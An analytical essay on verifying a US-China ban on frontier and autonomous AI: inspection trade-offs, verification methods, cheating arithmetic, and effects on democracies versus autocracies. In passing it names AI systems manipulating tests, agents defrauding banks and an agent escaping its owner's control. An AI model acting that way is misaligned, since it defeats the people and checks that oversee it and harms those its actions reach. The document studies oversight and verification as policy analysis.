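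One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had good reason to be intrusive, since Iraq had made about 84,000 litres of anthrax spores, and Davis reports that the inspectors believed Iraq kept its germ-weapons capability until 1995. But thorough inspection also meant visiting military bases and presidential sites. Saddam Hussein feared that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and reporters later found that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between thorough inspection and the inspected state's security in the interwar rivalry among the great powers and in the Cold War. Together, the three contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

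A foreign inspector in an AI data centre might learn which computing jobs the army runs, how to get into the network and which cooling pump to sabotage. The trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting secrets is probably harsher for a closed state, because it has more left to reveal. Anyone can read about American data centres in planning applications, company accounts and newspapers, so Beijing would learn less from inspecting them than Washington would from inspecting Chinese ones.

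AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work on site at each other's leading AI companies and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. It argues that this would make little difference to secrecy because AI companies already leak. Staff move between rivals, spies can bribe or coerce insiders, and few companies could keep out a determined state hacker. This is a fair point about trade secrets, but it is weaker for military projects, which governments guard much better and where they would be most likely to break the ban.

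Some checks, such as limits on the cables between groups of chips, reveal less than others. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, these checks are more useful than their modest technical interest suggests, because they increase assurance of compliance without making any state easier to attack.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher sorts 28 possible verification methods by purpose. Eight would uncover or deter secret projects, 12 would monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five would check what known chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects, and regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem.

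The table sorts the main methods by how much they depend on freedoms in the country under suspicion.

| Method | Dependence on local freedoms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | High | They need someone safe to tell and protection afterwards |
| Signed statements from several employees | High | A signature means little if nobody dares to refuse |
| Interviews | High | Witnesses may fear for their jobs or families |
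| Searches under a local judge's warrant | High | The judge has to be willing to search state property |
| Spies, intercepted messages and defectors | Moderate | They work in closed states, but recruiting is harder |
| Foreign inspectors on site | Low | They need access and can see for themselves |
| Chip counts from factory records | Low | Most records are abroad, though China also makes its own chips |
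| Satellite images and power use | Low | No one on the ground has to cooperate |
| Tests of released models | Low | An unexplained jump in ability suggests forbidden work |

Biopreparat gives a rough idea of the difference for whistleblowers. If it employed 25,000 people on average over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, it ran for 400,000 person-years before a senior insider exposed it. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of exposure in four years. If one insider in a thousand spoke up each year, the chance would be

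1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 86%.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and the Soviet rate is too low to use as a forecast because most of Biopreparat's staff knew only a small part of the program. But the gap is so wide that better estimates probably wouldn't close it.

Scher suggests ways to narrow it, such as offering asylum to a whistleblower's whole family. This would help an engineer who could get everyone out of the country, but China could take away the passports of everyone on the project. He also suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. As a precedent, he cites the CIA director's 1973 order that staff report any activity outside the agency's charter. The reports filled almost 700 pages. Some of their contents reached *The New York Times* the following year and led to the Senate investigation in which the toxin came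 to light. But a Chinese engineer who heard Xi Jinping make such a declaration would still have to guess whether Xi had approved the project.

The democratic handicap may shrink once AI systems can do most AI research because, as Scher points out, a secret project will need chips but few human experts. With 50 staff instead of 500, the chance of exposure in the open country falls from 86% to about 18%. Whistleblowers would then be a weak safeguard everywhere, and governments would depend mainly on finding the hardware.

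Hardware checks work nearly as well in closed states as in open ones, but a government is harder to catch than a company. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats to spread its training over several modest sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. One such site would draw about 3.5 megawatts before cooling, no more than many factories, and could reach the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three days. A satellite would probably not identify it. Analysts would have to notice that chips were missing from the records, which is difficult while nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already brought into China.

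Inspectors can also lose their access. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023 and stopped declaring how many warheads it had deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. An American or Chinese government could suspend an AI treaty in the same way, though the other side would at least know that something had changed.

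### Proposals for a pact without trust

Several proposals in 2026 assume that the United States and China will keep distrusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they agree in advance on warning signs that would lead both to slow or pause specified kinds of work, rather than negotiate a general speed limit. The signs could include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use.

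Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable and costly enough that keeping the deal is the rational choice. A simple calculation shows what that requires. If a government gains G from a breach that stays secret and loses L from one that others discover, it does better to comply when the chance of discovery is above

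G / (G + L).

If a government would gain three times as much from an undetected breach as it would lose by being caught, inspectors must catch more than 75% of breaches to deter it. If the loss is three times the gain, catching 25% is enough. Severe penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection, unless a government thinks that winning the AI race would put it beyond punishment.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement. The AI Frontiers essay mentions sabotaging chip suppliers or training runs if either side shuts inspectors out. Such threats might persuade a government to negotiate, but they would also make it more afraid of what inspectors might learn.

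Chinese and Western researchers are working together on gentler methods. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and warn that the methods vary in maturity. Joint work matters because neither government would rely on a device that the other had built alone. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and a treaty limiting such tests took effect two years later.

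### How democracies would probably respond

History suggests that a democracy's response depends on how much it thinks it has to lose. The United States accepted the biological weapons treaty without inspections, after giving up weapons that many officials considered unreliable. It insisted on inspectors for the 1987 treaty that abolished Soviet and American medium-range missiles, and the Senate approved that treaty by 93 votes to 5. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests.

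Most American officials now regard AI as at least as important as missiles, so the United States seems most likely to demand strong inspection and to refuse the ban if China rejected inspection. A formal treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Voters might punish a refusal, though. In an October poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

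The United States would also have to open its own laboratories to inspectors, which it has resisted before. In 2001 it rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty, saying they would endanger defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. American intelligence agencies might object to Chinese inspectors as strongly as Chinese agencies would to American ones. China would also have little reason to trust the American press to expose everything, given how long the bomblet stayed secret. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access and verification could disrupt even the two governments' planned talks on AI safety.

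Inspection could make a ban on large training runs acceptable to both sides, even though a small secret site might escape detection. It would do little for a ban on running agents, because a ministry could run one on 16 chips, and satellites, chip counts and site visits would probably miss it. Democracies would have to leave such use out of the treaty or accept a promise they could not check. The promise would be the worse option, because an authoritarian government could break it with much less fear that its own staff would expose the violation. The United States might accept the promise anyway if it thought a few small agents mattered little to the balance of power.

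## Whether unequal enforcement would shift power toward autocracies

A government that enforces a ban well ends up with less autonomous AI on its territory than one that enforces it badly. If such AI makes a country stronger, the better enforcer gives up more strength, so authoritarian states' advantage in policing would help democracies. A ban would favour autocracies only if something else were also true, most obviously that their governments cheated on it.

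### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an autocracy and a democracy each have 100 units of autonomous AI in private hands when a ban begins. The autocracy's police suppress 95 units and the democracy's suppress 80, which leaves 5 in the autocracy and 20 in the democracy. As long as both governments are honest, the democracy is 15 units ahead.

The autocracy's government could make up the difference with a secret programme. Suppose the programme has S units, stays hidden with probability p, and is worth nothing once other governments discover it. On average, the autocracy comes out ahead if

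S × p > 15.

A programme of 30 units with a 50% chance of staying hidden breaks even. With an 80% chance, 19 units would be enough. But the chance of staying hidden falls over time. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding the programme each year, it would have a 53% chance of staying hidden for six years and a 48% chance for seven.

The democracy's government might cheat too. Suppose both governments run secret programmes of 30 units. The autocracy has an 80% chance of hiding its programme, while the democracy has only a 30% chance because its staff can talk to reporters. The autocracy then has 5 + 24 = 29 units on average and the democracy has 20 + 9 = 29, so the autocracy's better secrecy exactly cancels the effect of the democracy's worse policing.

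### What hidden private AI is worth to a state

The example counts a unit in a furniture exporter's office as equal to a unit in an army laboratory, which is doubtful. A thousand offices with eight H100s each have 8,000 chips between them, but the army can't put those chips to work on one job, because the government doesn't know where they are and would have to shut them down if it found them. The chips still have some value to the country, because they save firms money and some of the profit ends up as tax.

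Illegal agents could also weaken a country. They might defraud its banks or break into its hospitals' computers, and in the worst case one might escape its owner's control. The table shows how the example changes with the value of an illegal private unit, where a government-controlled unit is worth 1.

| Value of an illegal private unit | Democracy's lead if neither government cheats | Secret programme the autocracy needs at even odds |
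|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | More than 30 units |
| 0.2 | 3 | More than 6 units |
| 0 | 0 | Any programme at all |
| −0.5 | −7.5 | None, since it is already ahead |

If illegal agents do more harm than good, better policing makes a country stronger, as a low crime rate does. But some of the harm would cross borders. An agent in Ohio can attack a bank in Shanghai, so poor American enforcement would also harm China.

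The two countries also wouldn't start out equal. If the democracy began with 300 units and the autocracy with 100, the same policing would leave them with 60 and 5. The democracy's lead would grow from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, but the gap between them would shrink from 200 units to 55. A ban can therefore increase a country's relative lead while making that lead much less useful.

### The American lead

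Scher and colleagues say one drawback of their draft agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A year later Mahmood cited estimates of six to twelve months.

Under the draft, American companies could keep using models they had already trained, so the United States would not immediately lose its present advantage. But it would lose the chance to turn a small lead into a large one, which could happen quickly if AI systems took over most AI research. A flat ban on autonomous AI would set the United States back further, because its companies would also have to switch off their best agents.

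The United States would keep a large advantage in hardware. Mahmood estimates that China produces around 4% as much AI computing capacity as the United States, and writes that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. The Scher draft leaves chips running in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that this might let a country that abandoned the agreement restart quickly, whereas rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. If the treaty collapsed, the United States would probably restart with far more chips than China, which gives China a reason to preserve the treaty.

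Giving up the lead would help every country that is behind, whatever its form of government. Mahmood writes that Russia is as much as four years behind the two leaders. A ban would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead of Russia, but also of India, France and Brazil. Losing the lead matters for the balance between democracies and autocracies mainly because China is the closest follower.

### Whether to wait until the lead is secure

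Some American policymakers want to refuse limits until the United States is further ahead. As Mahmood describes it, their argument starts from the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to limit strategic weapons when they were roughly equal, and New START in 2010 gave both sides the same ceiling on warheads. Other treaties came about when the weaker side decided it could not win and accepted a disadvantage. If Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls, China would fall further behind and might prefer a deal soon to a worse one later.

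A long lead would also protect against cheating, because a secret Chinese programme would need more time to catch up. AI companies also have commercial reasons to support this policy. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026 to extend the American lead. The company said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

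Extending an American lead of six to twelve months to the two years that these policymakers want would take another 12 to 18 months if Chinese developers made no progress, and two to three years if they progressed at half the American speed. Over those two to three years, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 9 to 27, at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume. Police would then have to look for much smaller clusters, and authoritarian states are likely to have their largest advantage in finding those. By waiting, the United States would therefore improve its bargaining position but make the eventual ban harder for itself to enforce.

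Scher and colleagues also object to pausing later because a country that waits might itself build a dangerous system before anyone recognised the danger. They thought in 2025 that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI's military value. A policy of pulling ahead of China before negotiating would give Beijing a good reason to build them.

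Mahmood finds no case in which a leading state gave up its overall strategic advantage by signing an agreement with a weaker rival. This history also counts against the people who cite it, because if leaders behave this way, a United States two years ahead would be less willing to accept limits than one six months ahead. Chinese leaders may expect this. In September 2026 Chinese experts told Qi, of the state newspaper *Global Times*, that American calls to slow AI down and American opposition to a moratorium were both attempts to contain China.

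Countries have sometimes given up a lead in one kind of weapon. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet government could accept the larger cut because it still had thousands of long-range warheads. An American government that regarded AI as the basis of all its future power would find a similar concession much harder.

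### The political cost of enforcement

Elected governments would face more political backlash than authoritarian ones for enforcing a ban. If the police search an innocent firm in Ohio, its owner can complain to a newspaper and vote for a candidate who promises repeal. If the same thing happens in Ningbo, the owner has fewer ways to punish the officials who ordered the search.

But a country doesn't necessarily lose power when its government loses an election. A new American president who had campaigned against the ban could withdraw from the treaty and let companies run agents again. Voters' opposition would then have shortened the ban rather than shifted power to China.

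China might gain more if an American government stayed in the treaty but stopped enforcing it properly. In the worked example, the democracy might then have 40 illegal units instead of 20. That would add to its lead if the units were useful, but it would also put the country in breach of the treaty. China could cite the breach whenever the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, and could use it as an excuse to relax its own enforcement.

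### Surveillance as legal tool AI

A ban on autonomous AI would leave autocrats with much of the AI that helps keep them in power, including face recognition that alerts a police officer.

The best evidence on how much face recognition helps an authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies awarded to face-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

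When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because police buy AI where they expect trouble, comparing places with more and less of it would be a misleading way to test whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought.

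Weather that usually favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger. The effect fell by more than half where the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras was one standard deviation larger. AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks made no detectable difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

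The estimate for AI without cameras is only borderline significant. The method also measures protests that a change in the weather can start or stop, and these may be less determined than protests that threaten a regime. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera 2024), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that security agencies often make these systems sound more powerful than they are. If so, some people may stay at home because they overestimate the cameras, which still helps the police prevent protests.

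The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract with a security agency in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers such as shops. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Political repression therefore helped to pay for China's AI industry, and a ban on autonomous AI would not interrupt that funding.

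### Exports of surveillance technology

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for face-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them, a small lead over the 215 made by American companies.

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such difference. Among autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of buying surveillance AI from China that year by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese systems after unrest, and governments facing unrest did not turn to American suppliers in the same way.

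Whether the technology keeps these governments in power is less clear. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. With so few countries, a difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Elections also became less fair in the countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest, with weaker evidence of a similar decline among those that bought from the United States. Beraja and colleagues think rulers' desire for tighter control probably led to both the purchases and the decline, so they do not claim that one caused the other.

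These exports still matter for relative power, because a ban would forbid the kind of AI in which the United States leads and allow a kind in which China leads. Governments whose police rely on Chinese software need Chinese updates and technicians, which gives Beijing some influence over them. But China would sell the same systems without a ban, so a ban would make them more important only by removing American AI agents that might have given Washington more influence.

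### Autocrats' need for soldiers and officials

A ban would also deny autocrats AI that could replace people who might refuse orders, which they might want more than better cameras. Every dictator depends on soldiers to shoot and officials to carry out orders. Sometimes these people refuse, though refusal does not always work. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership jailed him and sent the troops in under other officers. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup against Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed within days.

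Surveillance AI has already made autocrats somewhat less dependent on people. The 2023 study found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Martin Beraja told Olvera that governments short of money can get the deterrent effect of a patrol without paying for one. But an officer still has to go to the suspect's home and make the arrest. Autonomous AI could eventually replace that officer, the official who signs the order and the soldier who guards the prison.

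A flat ban on autonomy would apply to armed robots, but the Scher draft mostly would not, because it limits large training runs and makes exceptions for narrow systems, and an armed drone can run on a small, specialised model.

Democracies would also lose something under a ban, because machines can replace soldiers that voters do not want to send to war or that a small country does not have. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones, which he describes as AI-powered autonomous weapons, damaged three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, so it would probably lose more from a ban on such weapons.

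Autocrats would have an additional reason to cheat on a ban, because machines that never refuse an order are more useful to a ruler who fears a coup than to one who expects to leave office after an election. They also have reasons to want a ban on everyone else. According to Mahmood, China's top spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule. The party would probably prefer a ban that it enforced strictly on private citizens and quietly ignored itself.

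### Four possible outcomes

The table compares the effects on relative power, with the United States and China as the main rivals.

| Outcome | Who gains | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | The country that builds the most capable AI first, probably the United States | Its lead lasts and people can control what it builds |
| A ban that everyone keeps | China and other followers | The United States would otherwise have moved further ahead |
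| A ban with uneven policing but honest governments | The democracy, slightly | The private AI that its police miss does more good than harm |
| A ban with secret state cheating | The government that hides its programme better, probably an autocracy | The programme is large enough and stays under control |

Without a ban, a handful of people rather than a country might gain power, or nobody might if the AI escaped control.

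A ban that every country obeys would make the United States give up its lead only if it would otherwise have kept it. If Chinese companies would have overtaken American ones in 2029, a ban signed in 2027 would protect the United States from falling behind, and China would be the country giving up an advantage. Americans who expect to win the race and Chinese who expect to catch up can both think that a ban favours the other side, so a treaty is easiest to agree on when both countries are unsure who would win.

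Uneven policing by honest governments probably matters least. It changes how many hobbyists and small firms run illegal agents, and most of these agents would have little effect on their country's military power. The exception is an agent that causes a disaster. Such an agent is more likely to come from the country with weaker policing, but the damage may be worldwide.

Secret cheating could shift far more power, since a state can concentrate thousands of chips on military work. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that an autocracy could hide such a project for years. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false suspicion could therefore restart the race as easily as a real violation.

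How much a democracy should fear this outcome depends partly on why it wanted a ban. If advanced AI is as hard to control as Scher and colleagues believe, a government that cheats is more likely to cause a catastrophe, with its own people among the victims, than to gain an advantage. If AI turns out to be fairly easy to control, that government could gain a decisive military lead over the countries that complied.
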